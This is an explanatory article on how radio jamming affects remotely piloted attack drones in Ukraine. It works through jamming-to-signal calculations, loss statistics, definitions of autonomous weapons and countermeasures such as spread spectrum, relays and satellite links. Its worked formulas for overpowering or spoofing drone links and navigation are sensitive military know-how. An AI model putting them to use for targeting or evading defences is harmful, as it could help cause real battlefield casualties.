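# Communications jamming and the delegation of attack decisions to weapons

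## What does jamming do to a remotely operated weapon?

Jamming means transmitting radio interference so that a receiver can no longer pick out the signal it needs. It is one branch of electronic warfare, the military use of the radio spectrum to disrupt, deceive or locate an opponent's systems, and armies have done it for about as long as they have had radios. It matters more now because many armed drones depend on a person some kilometres away who steers the drone, looks through its camera and decides what it will hit. The person does this over an operator link, a two-way connection that carries commands to the drone and sends video and status back. If jamming cuts the link, the operator can no longer control the drone, which is still in the air with its explosive on board.

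Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies have jammed each other's drones and looked for ways to complete their own attacks despite jamming. Some engineers try to maintain the radio link. Others let software on the drone carry out some or all of the attack without it, which raises the question of who decides to use force. How much of that decision passes to the machine depends a good deal on what fails and when in the flight it fails.

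### One attack, from launch to impact

The typical case is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap attack drone that a pilot flies through its own camera. Pilots fly these drones by line of sight and within a small radius, according to *The Future of Drones in Ukraine*, a conference report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Jajcay (2025), a former Slovak officer who spent six months on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas region, describes the craft in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*. It has four propellers, measures seven to twelve inches along each side, and carries up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive. It can be used only once because it flies into the target and detonates.

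A strike starts with a request. Before takeoff the team needs a free radio frequency, and finding one in a busy sector can take half an hour because as many as a dozen teams may be sharing a handful of channels. The operator then puts on goggles showing video from the drone's forward camera. A navigator, who usually sees the same video as well as views from other reconnaissance assets, tells the operator where to go. From takeoff, the operator's stick movements travel by radio to a receiver on the drone, and a transmitter on the drone sends video back to the goggles. The operator uses this video to correct the drone's course until impact. In good conditions, Jajcay's team took about 15 minutes from request to impact. These drones cannot really hover or fly slowly, so an operator who loses contact for a few seconds cannot hold the drone in place until the signal comes back.

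Commands and video are separate radio signals, even when their frequencies are close together. *Survey on Intentional Interference Techniques of GNSS Signals and Radio Links* (Dułowicz, Skokowski and Kelner, 2025) shows that a typical commercial drone's control signal occupies narrow slices of spectrum, each up to 2 megahertz wide, while its video occupies a continuous block of about 9 megahertz at lower power. A jammer can therefore target one signal without jamming the other.

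Many weapons also depend on satellite navigation, which is easy to disturb because the signals are very weak by the time they reach a receiver. Jajcay's drones had no GPS receiver, compass or inertial navigation system, partly to save money and partly because widespread jamming would often have made GPS useless. More expensive weapons do rely on GPS. Kyiv Independent's *The Invisible War* recounts that Ukraine received American GPS-guided Excalibur artillery shells in March 2022, and that a year later they suddenly began to miss. Guided bombs and long-range rockets had similar problems the following month. Nobody steers an Excalibur shell after firing, so there was no operator link to cut. The jamming made these weapons less accurate, but people still exercised control at the moment of firing, as they had before.

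Navigation receivers are also the usual targets of spoofing, the sending of false signals that a receiver accepts as real. Dułowicz and colleagues explain that a spoofer can feed a moving drone a single fixed position, or a false track that leads somewhere else. Whereas jamming leaves the receiver unable to work out its position, spoofing gives it a wrong one, possibly with no sign that anything is amiss. Ukraine's Pokrova system appears able to do both to Russian missiles. In principle an attacker can spoof a command link too, but Schwennesen, in *Eyewitness to war*, judges Russian electronic warfare far more effective at broadband noise than at systematic spoofing. Noise is therefore the usual threat to FPV pilots, though Schwennesen adds that interference with control links has not broken Ukraine's use of small drones.

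### How much noise is enough?

What counts is the strength of the jamming compared with the strength of the wanted signal, measured at the receiver that has to make sense of it. Engineers call this the jamming-to-signal ratio, or J/S. If both signals travel through open space, it is:

J/S = (Pj·Gj)/(Ps·Gs) × (ds/dj)²

J is the jamming power that arrives at the receiver and S is the power of the wanted signal arriving there. Pj and Ps are the powers of the two transmitters, the jammer's and the sender's. Gj and Gs are their antenna gains, meaning how strongly each antenna concentrates its power towards the receiver. Power multiplied by gain gives the effective radiated power, so the first fraction simply compares how loud the two transmitters are. The second compares distances: ds runs from the sender to the receiver and dj from the jammer to the receiver. The square is there because radio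 power thins out with the square of the distance. (The fuller version in RF Essentials' *How do I calculate the effective radiated power required*, an engineering reference, also has terms for losses and for how well the receiving antenna picks up each source. The short form assumes that these make no difference.)

If an operator is 10 kilometres from the drone and a jammer with equal radiated power is 1 kilometre from it, the first fraction is 1 and the second is (10/1)², or 100. The jamming therefore reaches the drone 100 times stronger than the operator's commands. This is a difference of 20 decibels, since every 10 decibels means another factor of ten. To match the jamming, the operator would need 100 times the power or would have to come within a kilometre of the drone. A jammer 1 kilometre away with one hundredth of the operator's power would still match the operator's signal, which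 is why a small portable device can protect a vehicle or a group of soldiers against a much stronger transmitter far away.

Warrington (2022), in *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links*, uses "parity distance" for the distance between two radios at which the wanted signal and the jamming are equally strong at the receiver. Inside that distance, the wanted signal gets through. In Warrington's worked example, the radios are 3 kilometres apart and the jammer is 4 kilometres from the receiving radio. The parity distance is about 2.5 kilometres, so the link is jammed. With the jammer at 3 kilometres, the parity distance falls to about 1.9 kilometres; with the jammer at 5, it rises to about 3.1, just enough to restore contact. In all three cases it is roughly 63 percent of the jammer's distance. For any given pair of transmitters, halving the distance to the jammer therefore halves the distance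 at which the operator can still get through.

A link can still work when J/S is above zero decibels, though, and can fail when it is below. Barajas, Jeardoe and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Control Loops in Autonomous Vehicles Under Adversarial Jamming*, cite earlier experiments in which jammers tailored to a drone's control protocol broke the link at much lower ratios than plain noise needed. Links also tend to get worse before they fail completely. Interference delays some messages and destroys others, and both affect a pilot steering by live video. In the team's own test, a five-second burst of interference disturbed the path of a small wheeled robot driving around a one-metre square, and how far the robot strayed depended heavily on how quickly the connection came back.

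The formula can also overstate the jammer's advantage, because it assumes that all the jamming power lands in the channel the receiver is using. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist better known as "Flash", says that Russian drone operators increasingly hop between frequencies across a range of 300–600 megahertz, and that simple broad-spectrum jamming no longer works against them, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's prominent drone expert "Flash"* (2026). If a jammer has to spread its power evenly over 300 megahertz to catch a control signal 2 megahertz wide, only one part in 150 of its power falls within the signal's channel at a given moment. That loss of almost 22 decibels more than cancels the 20-decibel advantage in the example above. Frequency hopping has limits of its own, but it means the hundred-to-one figure does not always hold.

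### Why the last stretch is the weakest

As a drone flies towards its target, it often moves away from its operator and towards a jammer, so the distances in the formula change in the jammer's favour. Soldiers put jammers where they expect drones to attack. The Kyiv Independent describes "trench" devices, with a reach of up to 10 kilometres, meant to shield small groups of soldiers from reconnaissance and FPV drones. Many vehicles and infantry units also carry portable jammers.

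The table below extends the worked example to a whole flight, in which the drone flies in a straight line from the operator to a jammer 11 kilometres away. All the transmitters radiate equal power in open space, and the jammer covers both the command and the video frequencies at full strength. The figures are illustrative calculations rather than measurements.

| Drone's distance from operator | Drone's distance from jammer | J/S for commands, at the drone | J/S for video, at the operator |
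|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 10 km | −20 dB | −21 dB |
| 5.5 km | 5.5 km | 0 dB | −6 dB |
| 10 km | 1 km | +20 dB | −1 dB |
| 10.9 km | 0.1 km | +41 dB | about 0 dB |

For the first half of the trip, the operator's commands are stronger than the jamming when they reach the drone. After the midpoint the jamming is stronger, and over the last 900 metres its advantage grows by another 21 decibels, more than a factor of a hundred. The commands are therefore weakest relative to the jamming in the terminal phase, the last seconds or hundreds of metres before impact, when steering has to be most precise.

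This kind of radio link also needs a line of sight between the antennas, which a drone can lose as it descends to attack. Jajcay found that drones began to lose contact as they neared the ground, where obstacles came between them and an operator up to 10 kilometres away. In some cases the team could not attack a target because it was behind a hill or a tall building. To work around this, pilots would climb, point the drone at the target and hope that inertia would carry it there after the signal was lost. This made attacks on a doorway or a basement entrance much less precise.

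Pilots would still lose drones in the last few metres without any enemy jamming. Jajcay calls the unreliable radio link by far the greatest obstacle to using these drones successfully. Hills, buildings and crowded frequencies all contribute, although enemy jamming alone brought down the drone in 31 percent of his team's sorties.

Low flight makes the arithmetic worse too. When antennas are close to the ground, the signal that bounces off the earth partly cancels the one that arrives directly, and engineers switch to what they call the two-ray model. In the version Warrington uses, the loss in decibels is:

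L = 120 + 40·log₁₀(d) − 20·log₁₀(ht) − 20·log₁₀(hr)

Here d is the distance in kilometres, and ht and hr are the heights of the transmitting and receiving antennas in metres. The 40 in front of the distance term means that received power falls with the fourth power of distance instead of the square. If both paths in the first example followed this rule, with the operator's and the jammer's antennas at equal heights, the advantage of 100 to 1 would become 10,000 to 1, or 40 decibels. Each time the drone halves its height, the operator's signal loses about another 6 decibels. A jammer a few hundred metres away may be close enough for the open-space rule still to apply, in which case the drone's descent weakens the operator's signal but barely affects the jammer's. The model ignores terrain and vegetation, so it gives only an estimate, but the estimate is consistent with Jajcay's experience.

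### Two links, two places to fail

The last two columns of the table differ because the commands and the video are received in different places. The drone receives the commands, so a jammer beside the target is right next to the receiver it has to overpower. The operator's goggles receive the video, and they are 11 kilometres from the jammer. With equal power, the jamming never becomes clearly stronger than the video signal. In practice, a hill may well block a ground jammer at that distance, which would help the operator further.

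Warrington distinguishes three outcomes of jamming a two-way link: contact in neither direction, in one direction only, or in both. Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025) includes a real example of the one-way case, an image from a Russian FPV drone under jamming. The message RXLOSS on the screen means that the drone has lost contact with the pilot's remote control, but the picture was still coming through. A pilot in that position can watch the drone's final seconds but can't control it.

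In the opposite failure, the pilot can still control the drone but loses the video. Beskrestnov reported that Russian forces were concentrating on suppressing the video channels of Ukrainian FPV drones, according to 112.ua's *Russian EW blinding Ukrainian FPV drones*, and he has since urged Ukrainian manufacturers to deliver video jammers to their own troops more quickly. To block the video, a jammer has to overpower the drone's signal at the pilot's receiver, which takes more power, a better antenna or a better position than the table assumes. This becomes easier at the very end of the flight, when the drone drops behind trees and buildings and its video signal fades even without jamming.

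These losses affect human control differently. A pilot who loses the command link may see that the vehicle ahead is an ambulance but be unable to turn the drone away. If only the video is lost, the pilot can still steer the drone off course but cannot tell whether there is a reason to.

Depending on its design, a jammed drone crashes, lands where it is or, in the best case, flies back to base. Flying back requires navigation equipment, so a drone like Jajcay's, which has no compass or navigation system, can't do it.

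### Which weapons count as autonomous?

A designer can also make the drone continue its attack when the link fails. Whether that makes it an autonomous weapon depends on the definition, and the Congressional Research Service (2026), the research arm of the US Congress, notes that international forums have not agreed on one. The most widely cited definition comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets ...". A system that can do this still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and able to override it. The wording has remained almost unchanged since 2012, although Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the newer text omits the word "human" before "operator" but defines an operator as a person.

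A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It may track a target, home in on it and time the shot by itself, provided that the operator chooses the target. The Department of Defense counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, but not a particular model of tank. So a drone that dives onto the one truck its pilot marked is semi-autonomous, even if it loses its link on the way down, whereas a drone that searches for any truck of that type is autonomous. The ordinary FPV drone seems to fall outside the department's directive, which does not apply to munitions that an operator guides by hand.

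People often confuse these categories, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out. The American definitions may also change. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

A human control standard is any rule on how much human judgment or intervention the use of a weapon requires, whatever the weapon's category. The American standard requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase contains no minimum and no reference to a live connection, so a cut link does not automatically breach the standard.

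The central question about a jammed weapon is which decisions its operator can no longer make, and that depends on when the link fails. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* explains that some Ukrainian FPV drones can already complete the final approach on their own after losing the signal, but a pilot must first fly them within reach of the target, and the attack may fail if the connection drops too early. A pilot who loses contact in the last seconds has already picked the target but can no longer steer, or take a second look and call off the attack. If the link fails several minutes earlier, the pilot may not have chosen a target, and a weapon that attacks anyway has to choose one itself. The case for letting the machine steer is much easier to make than the case for letting it choose the target.

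## How many drones has electronic warfare stopped in Ukraine?

The case for letting a drone steer itself depends partly on how often jamming would otherwise stop it, but nobody has published a definitive count. The closest is Jajcay's tally for his own team in 2024 and 2025, in which enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31 percent of sorties. A less well-sourced claim from the same period puts the share at half or more. A third to a half is therefore a reasonable working range for radio-controlled FPV drones on heavily contested parts of the front in those two years. Most of the larger figures in circulation count drones lost to every cause or come from people with a stake in the answer.

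### 2022 and 2023: losses from every cause

The early figures mostly concern reconnaissance drones, which crews hope to fly again. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi and colleagues, 2022), published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, is based on operational data that the Ukrainian General Staff gathered between February and July 2022. According to Aviation Week's *Ukrainian Conflict Holds Lessons On Dispersal, Munitions*, the report found that Ukraine had lost as much as 90 percent of its drones in the first months of the war. A multicopter survived about three flights on average, and a fixed-wing drone about six.

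These numbers are more consistent than they seem. If a drone lasts three flights on average, about one flight in three ends in a loss. A fleet that loses a third of its drones on each flight will shrink by 90 percent after six flights without replacements. The 90 percent therefore describes losses accumulated over months, and the risk on any single flight was much lower. The share of losses due to jamming is unknown. Skilled crews made their drones last longer by planning routes behind terrain, but terrain protects drones from gunfire as well as jamming, so the crews' success doesn't show how many losses jamming caused.

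The best-known figure comes from *Meatgrinder*, another RUSI report, published in May 2023. Based on three interviews, Watling and Reynolds (2023) put Ukrainian losses at about 10,000 drones a month. They wrote that Russian interference with satellite navigation was contributing to these losses, but Forces News' *Ukraine losing 10,000 UAV drones a month as it battles Russia* attributed all 10,000 to Russian electronic warfare and counter-drone weapons. The Washington Post's *The Ukraine war is revolutionizing military technology. Whoever masters it wins* (2023) was more careful and listed bullets and missiles alongside jamming. In Breaking Defense's *Write algorithms, wage EW, share data*, Watling described the figure as the level of equipment that both sides were going through. Calculating a loss rate would also require knowing how many drones Ukraine flew that month.

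A Russian counter-drone unit on the front near Bakhmut gave a much higher figure, telling the newspaper Izvestia that 90 percent of the FPV drones Ukraine sent up never reached their targets. EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones 'Fall Prey' To Russian EW Attacks* attributes all these losses to electronic warfare in its headline, but the article also cites distance and terrain that blocked the radio link. The unit's job was to stop drones, so it had a strong incentive to report a high number, though the figure may still have been roughly right for one sector in one period.

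### How jammers got smaller

Jammers changed while these counts were appearing. According to *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study from the French think tank Ifri, Russia first responded to Ukrainian reconnaissance drones with large jamming systems on trucks. Ukrainian crews then added signal amplifiers, remote antennas and extra batteries, which extended the drones' range to 10.5 kilometres by autumn 2022. FPV drones arrived in early 2023, and over that year jammers shrank from multi-ton trucks to devices weighing 1 to 30 kilograms.

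Russian forces were using both large and small systems by the spring of 2023. Watling and Reynolds found about one major system for every 10 kilometres of front, usually about 7 kilometres behind the line. Ukrainian forces estimated that each platoon in Russia's line infantry had at least one counter-drone system, usually a directional jammer or equipment for hijacking drones. The small devices have much less power, but they need little when they are right beside the target.

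Ukraine's production also grew. Andriy Znaichenko, director of the Ukrainian manufacturer Kvertus, told the Kyiv Independent that his company had made dozens of anti-drone rifles at the start of the invasion, then hundreds, and thousands by early 2024. By November 2024, jammers that armies had once kept for their most valuable equipment were common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles, according to a Reuters report in the Christian Science Monitor.

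A jammer has to transmit on the frequencies the drone uses, so one way to evade it is to change them. Kostiuk and colleagues describe Russian and Ukrainian units listening for each other's drone signals during 2023 and then jamming those specific frequencies. Drone makers moved to other frequencies, and the jammers had to follow. Znaichenko, who sells competing equipment, said that some foreign manufacturers were still offering jammers for frequencies that had been out of use in the war for two to three years. RUSI's *Mass Precision Strike* estimates that drones need new software, sensors and radios every six to 12 weeks to remain effective. A hit rate from March may therefore describe a drone and a jammer that are both out of service by June.

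Jajcay was still flying drones with unencrypted analog radio in 2024 and 2025, and he found digital transmission and frequency hopping rare. In his experience, FPV flights became effectively impossible when enemy jammers were on. An average such as 31 percent combines hours when almost nothing got through with hours when jamming was hardly a problem.

### Hit rates since 2024

FPV drones never come back, so the newer figures count hits instead of losses. In July 2024 Max Makarchuk, who led work on artificial intelligence at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology accelerator, told Reuters that the share of FPV drones reaching their targets was constantly falling. Hunder (2024) reported in *Ukraine rushes to create AI-enabled war drones* that most units were hitting their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time, and new pilots as little as 10 percent. Makarchuk predicted that drones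 operated by AI might reach about 80 percent. His job was to promote the technology, and he gave no test results to support the forecast.

He also didn't explain what counted as a hit, or whether the total included drones that failed before takeoff. According to the later Reuters report, he considered jamming the main problem. It seems not to be the only one, because new pilots face the same jammers as everybody else but, by his figures, hit far less often. Some of that gap is probably related to jamming, since an experienced pilot will be better at avoiding it or at lining up the drone before the signal is lost.

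A March 2025 Forbes article by David Hambling, summarised by Euromaidan Press (2025), said that jamming reportedly brings down "at least half of FPVs before they can reach the target". This is the upper end of the working range given above. The figure separates jamming from other causes, but the summary doesn't identify who did the counting.

Jajcay's tally, published that June, is the most useful because he explains what he counted. In 43 percent of his team's sorties, the drone hit the intended target and exploded. In about another 10 percent, it hit the target but the warhead didn't go off. The team's hit rate was therefore about 53 percent if those failed warheads are included.

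The success rate is lower if the count includes drones that never took off. About a quarter of the drones could not fly because of a technical fault, so for every 100 delivered, about 75 flew and about 32 hit and exploded (or slightly more, because crews could repair some of the faulty ones). If the count also includes missions that commanders requested but the team had to decline, the rate drops to between 20 and 30 percent. One team in one sector can thus truthfully report anything from 20 to 53 percent, depending on what it counts. Makarchuk's range of 30 to 50 percent falls within that, and apparent differences in performance between units may sometimes reflect only different ways of counting.

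The 31 percent also understates the effect of jamming because it leaves out missions that the team declined because of electronic interference. For the success rate to fall from 43 percent to between 20 and 30 percent when declined missions are counted, the team must have declined between 43 and 115 missions for every 100 it flew. Jajcay gives weather, technical problems and electronic interference as the reasons, but doesn't say how many missions the team declined for each.

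The newest totals are far larger and harder to interpret. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said in January 2026 that drones had hit 819,737 Russian targets the previous year, as hirado.hu's *Ukrajnai háború* (2026) reported. Ukraine produced close to three million FPV drones in 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. The ratio of these figures, 27 percent, is not a hit rate, because Zelensky's total covers every kind of drone, including bombers that can return and strike again, and some of the FPV drones built that year will have been faulty, in storage or one of several that crews sent at the same target.

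The number of drones launched isn't known accurately enough to work out what percentage electronic warfare has stopped. Hunder wrote in mid-2024 that the two armies were using up thousands of FPV drones each week. Ukraine alone made more than two million that year, according to Kostiuk and colleagues, or almost 40,000 a week. Production may have grown late in the year, and "thousands" may be imprecise, but an estimate of total launches could still be wrong by a factor of several.

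| Period | Figure | Who counted | Out of what | Jamming separate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–July 2022 | Up to 90% lost; three or six flights per drone | Ukrainian General Staff, via Zabrodskyi and colleagues | Ukraine's drone inventory | No |
| Spring 2023 | About 10,000 lost a month | Interviewees of Watling and Reynolds | No total given | No |
| Undated, near Bakhmut | 90% fail to reach target | Russian counter-drone unit, via EurAsian Times | FPV drones sent up | No |
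| July 2024 | 30–50% hit; new pilots as low as 10% | Makarchuk, via Hunder | FPV drones, stage not stated | No |
| March 2025 | At least half brought down | Not named; Forbes, via Euromaidan Press | FPV drones, presumably launched | Yes |
| 2024–2025 | 43% hit and explode; 31% jammed by the enemy | Jajcay | Sorties flown by one team | Yes |
| 2025 | 819,737 targets hit | Ukrainian government, via hirado.hu | No launches given | No |

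In 2026 RUSI researchers found that about 10 percent of Ukraine's long-range attack drones reach their targets when Russian air defences are saturated or broken through, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Figures for long-range drones don't belong in this series because those drones travel much further than FPV drones and have to get past missiles and guns. Their low success rate is weak evidence of how jamming affects FPV pilots.

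### What else brings a drone down

Friendly jamming also stops drones. About 3 percent of Jajcay's sorties failed because his own side switched on its jammers without telling the team. When the team was warned, it had to keep its drones on the ground, sometimes for several hours. Ukrainian infantry and vehicle crews would also turn on their portable jammers when they heard any drone, without checking whose it was. Kostiuk and colleagues say that Ukraine's electronic warfare is less centralised than Russia's and that this causes coordination problems. Central control does not guarantee coordination, however, since Watling and Reynolds found that Russian crews showed little interest in preventing their jamming from interfering with other units.

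Also, two drones on the same channel will usually interfere with each other until one crashes, and at least 3 percent of all the missions Jajcay's team flew failed for this reason. Enemy drones can cause this interference by accident if they use the same frequencies.

Causes other than enemy jamming also stop drones. Wind, rain, snow and fog kept Jajcay's drones from flying. So did darkness, which lasts about 14 hours a day in a Ukrainian winter, because few of the drones had night vision. Small Wars Journal (2026) also lists dust, icing, cold, and opponents who shoot drones down or knock them out of the air. The faults that Jajcay found before takeoff were most often in the control receiver or the video transmitter. Batteries often died in flight.

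Pilots make mistakes as well. The standard Ukrainian course took about five weeks, but most of the pilots Jajcay met had learned on the job instead. Even experienced pilots routinely missed their targets or flew into trees and power lines. The drones descend from racing models built to be agile rather than easy to fly. Small Wars Journal also describes flying them as mentally demanding.

In Jajcay's account, successful strikes, duds, enemy jamming, friendly jamming and interference from other drones add up to about 90 percent of sorties. That leaves about 10 percent for all other failures, including flat batteries, collisions with trees and signals lost behind hills. This seems too little, since he also calls the unreliable radio link the greatest obstacle and says that misses were routine. The figures may be rough, or pilots may not always be able to tell why a drone was lost. In their goggles,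 the picture may break up in much the same way when a drone flies behind a building as when it is jammed. If so, some of the losses counted in the 31 percent had other causes.

### How many would have hit without jamming?

Jamming prevents fewer hits than the number of drones it brings down, because some of those drones would have missed anyway. In 100 of Jajcay's sorties, enemy jamming brings down 31 drones, and 43 of the other 69, or 62 percent, hit their target and explode. If the 31 jammed drones would otherwise have done as well as the rest, the team's success rate without enemy jamming would have been 62 percent instead of 43, so jamming prevented about 19 successful strikes per 100 sorties. The actual number could be anywhere from 0, if all 31 would have failed anyway, to 31, if all would have succeeded.

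The true figure may be below 19, because jammed drones probably weren't a random sample. Soldiers put jammers around the things they most want to protect, which may also have more guns, nets or cover around them. But the figure could also be too low, because the calculation leaves out missions that jamming prevented from starting.

Makarchuk's forecast of an 80 percent hit rate for AI-operated drones is close to what Jajcay's team might have achieved with no enemy jamming. If a hit means reaching the target, whether or not the warhead works, 53 of the team's 69 unjammed drones hit, or 77 percent. To reach 80 percent, onboard guidance would have to cancel almost the whole effect of jamming or make up for it by preventing ordinary misses. This compares one team's records with one official's guess, but it suggests that 80 percent was near the optimistic end.

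A comparison of results before and after jamming began would be better evidence, and one exists for GPS-guided Excalibur shells. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Russian electronic warfare cut the shells' accuracy from 70 percent to 6 percent at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. A shell has no pilot who might be tired or badly trained, and its design stayed much the same, so jamming plausibly caused most of the drop. FPV drones offer no such comparison because their pilots, radios and targets all changed while jammers were spreading.

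### Why better numbers are hard to get

Both armies presumably know more than they publish. If one published an accurate figure for how many drones get through, the other could use it to work out which of its jammers work and where to put more of them. Kostiuk and colleagues found that some Ukrainian companies wouldn't give interviews or share technical data, partly because of wartime rules, and warn that tactical lessons can go out of date within weeks. Even RUSI's researchers, who have unusually good access to the front, describe *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* as a series of field notes rather than an academic study, based on two visits in November 2024 and January 2025.

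Many of those who do speak publicly have something to sell or defend. Anatoliy Khrapchynsky, deputy head of a Ukrainian company that makes anti-drone rifles, told the Kyiv Independent that Russian electronic warfare is overrated. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, had called Russia's numerical advantage in electronic warfare systems a major threat, in an article that also listed what his own forces needed. Ukrainian officers also make large claims for their own jamming. Maksym Skoretskyi, who heads electronic warfare for Ukraine's Ground Forces, says it neutralises more than half of Russian aerial targets, according to Censor.NET's *More than 50% of enemy aerial targets are jammed by EW systems*. He doesn't say how many targets there were or how many were drones.

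Online videos are a poor guide to how many drones electronic warfare has stopped, because crews have little reason to post footage from a drone that loses its link on the way to the target. The clips that circulate show drones flying through open hatches and into buildings, but Jajcay says such strikes are rare exceptions.

"Stopped" is hard to define. Laichter and Moroziuk (2026), in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, interviewed a Ukrainian officer whose unit jams Russian drones that respond by turning back towards the last place where they had a good signal. The drones come forward again when the jamming ends, so the unit can switch it on and off to keep a drone in one place until it runs out of fuel. For a time, the unit could also pose as the operator and send a false command that made drones disconnect and fall. After it set up a new system, Russian drones began to fly around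 the area. A detour uses up some of a drone's range and may save the target, but it leaves no wreck to count.

The drones in the older statistics are also becoming less typical. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that by September 2026, fibre-optic drones made up 70 percent of those that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about 20 percent. Radio jamming can't cut a cable connection, so Jajcay's 31 percent now applies to a much smaller share of the Guard's drones.

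## Can better communications keep the operator connected?

The National Guard's move to fibre-optic cable is the simplest answer to jamming, because it replaces the radio signal that an opponent can drown out. Engineers can also make the radio signal harder to jam, relay it from drone to drone, or send it through a satellite. By late 2026, a pilot can often stay in control until impact if the target is within about 25 kilometres. Beyond that distance the connection is less certain, and a single American company owns the best one available.

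### Spreading the signal

Frequency hopping forces a jammer to spread its power thinly because only the two ends of the link have the hop sequence. Direct-sequence spread spectrum gets a similar result without hopping. The transmitter multiplies each bit of data by a fast code, which spreads the signal over a much wider band than the data needs. The receiver multiplies everything it picks up by the same code. This returns the wanted signal to its original width but spreads out the jamming, which doesn't match the code. A filter then removes most of the jamming.

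Engineers call the improvement processing gain:

G = W/R

W is the width of the band in hertz and R is the data rate in bits per second. A link that sends 10 kilobits a second over 10 megahertz has a gain of 1,000, or 30 decibels. If the receiver needs the wanted signal to be ten times stronger than the leftover interference, that uses up 10 decibels, and the link can work through jamming 100 times stronger than the signal. Jamming is that strong at the drone when the pilot is 10 kilometres away and an equally powerful jammer is 1 kilometre away.

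The gain comes from spreading a small amount of data over a lot of spectrum, so video benefits much less. Live video at 5 megabits a second over the same 10 megahertz has a gain of only 2, and it fails unless the signal is about five times stronger than the jamming. Spectrum is also scarce at the front, and a jammer that is close enough can overload the receiver's input stage before the code can reduce the jamming.

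Another option is to keep a second link ready on a different band. In the robot experiment by Barajas and colleagues, when software detected jamming, it moved the traffic to a standby radio in 141 milliseconds on average. The robot's path error was 79 percent smaller than with a single radio that had to disconnect and rejoin on the other band. The jammer in this test was 2 to 4 metres away, sent a plain tone and stayed on one frequency. The researchers acknowledge that a jammer can defeat the method by following the link from band to band.

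Ukraine has used the Hornet, an American-made attack drone, since spring 2025. Its control channel uses LoRa, a low-rate spread-spectrum protocol, on frequencies that Russian troops use for their own tactical radios. Shumlianskyi (2026) points out in *American Hornet*, which draws largely on Russian examinations of wreckage, that broadband jamming of this channel could also disrupt Russian units' communications.

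### Aiming the antenna

A directional antenna sends and receives mainly in one direction. This helps a drone on its way to a target, because its operator is behind it and the jammer is usually ahead. An antenna that picks up signals 100 times better from behind than from ahead cancels the same 20-decibel disadvantage. An array of small antennas can do this electronically and create a blind spot toward the jammer.

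Russia has been fitting its satellite navigation receivers with antenna arrays with more and more elements. Kostiuk and colleagues report that ordinary broadband jamming has become largely ineffective against these receivers, which has pushed Ukraine towards spoofing and corrupted data. But arrays cost more and weigh more than a simple aerial. The drone also has to keep the antenna facing the right way while it banks and dives, and if a jammer lies in the same direction as the operator, the antenna strengthens both signals equally.

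### Relays and mesh networks

A relay shortens the last radio link to the attacking drone. If the operator is 10 kilometres from the drone but a relay drone with the same power is 1 kilometre from it, a jammer at 1 kilometre loses its hundredfold advantage and only equals the relay's signal in strength. A relay high enough to see over hills and buildings also restores the line of sight that a descending drone loses. But the relay has to stay in the air near the front for the whole attack, and the Ukrainian ground-robot developers whom Kostiuk and colleagues interviewed found relay drones easy for the enemy to detect.

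In a mesh network, every drone relays messages for the others, so data can take a different route when one connection fails. An operator can control a Russian Shahed attack drone that has lost direct contact if nearby Shaheds still relay the signal, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026). A good link lets a person control the weapon, but that person may still attack civilians. Beskrestnov, the radio specialist, reported that Russian operators were controlling a group of these Shaheds when the drones hit a bus carrying miners near Ternivka on February 1, 2026, killing at least 12 people.

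Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* claims that an opponent has to jam every drone in a mesh to stop it. That may be true of the whole network, but a defender usually wants to stop the one drone that is diving at a vehicle. If that drone's nearest neighbour is 2 kilometres away and the jammer is 200 metres away, the jamming is again 100 times stronger than the signal, however many drones are in the air. Mesh control also requires many drones with compatible modems to fly at the same time, which is why the Institute for the Study of War doubted that Russia could use it to repeat the precise long-range strikes it had made with satellite links in January 2026.

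### Satellite links

A satellite terminal on the drone sends its signal upwards, so the distance to the operator hardly matters and a jammer on the ground is well outside the main beam. A Russian blogger quoted in DroneXL's *LUCAS Drone's Starlink Terminal Alarms Russian Military Analysts* (2026) called Starlink's beam "virtually impossible to jam with conventional electronic warfare systems". Kostiuk and colleagues, however, report that Russia's most powerful jammers effectively blind satellite communications above an altitude of 2 kilometres. Attack drones often fly much lower than that.

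Russia's brief use of Starlink showed how much difference a satellite link can make. The Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, has an average range of about 30 kilometres. In January 2026, Russian crews fitted Molniyas and larger drones with Starlink terminals and struck vehicles up to 100 kilometres behind the front. SpaceX, which runs Starlink, blocked the terminals on February 1. A Ukrainian brigade in the Zaporizhzhia area then reported fewer Russian FPV flights, and a Ukrainian drone commander thought Russia would need about six months to find an alternative.

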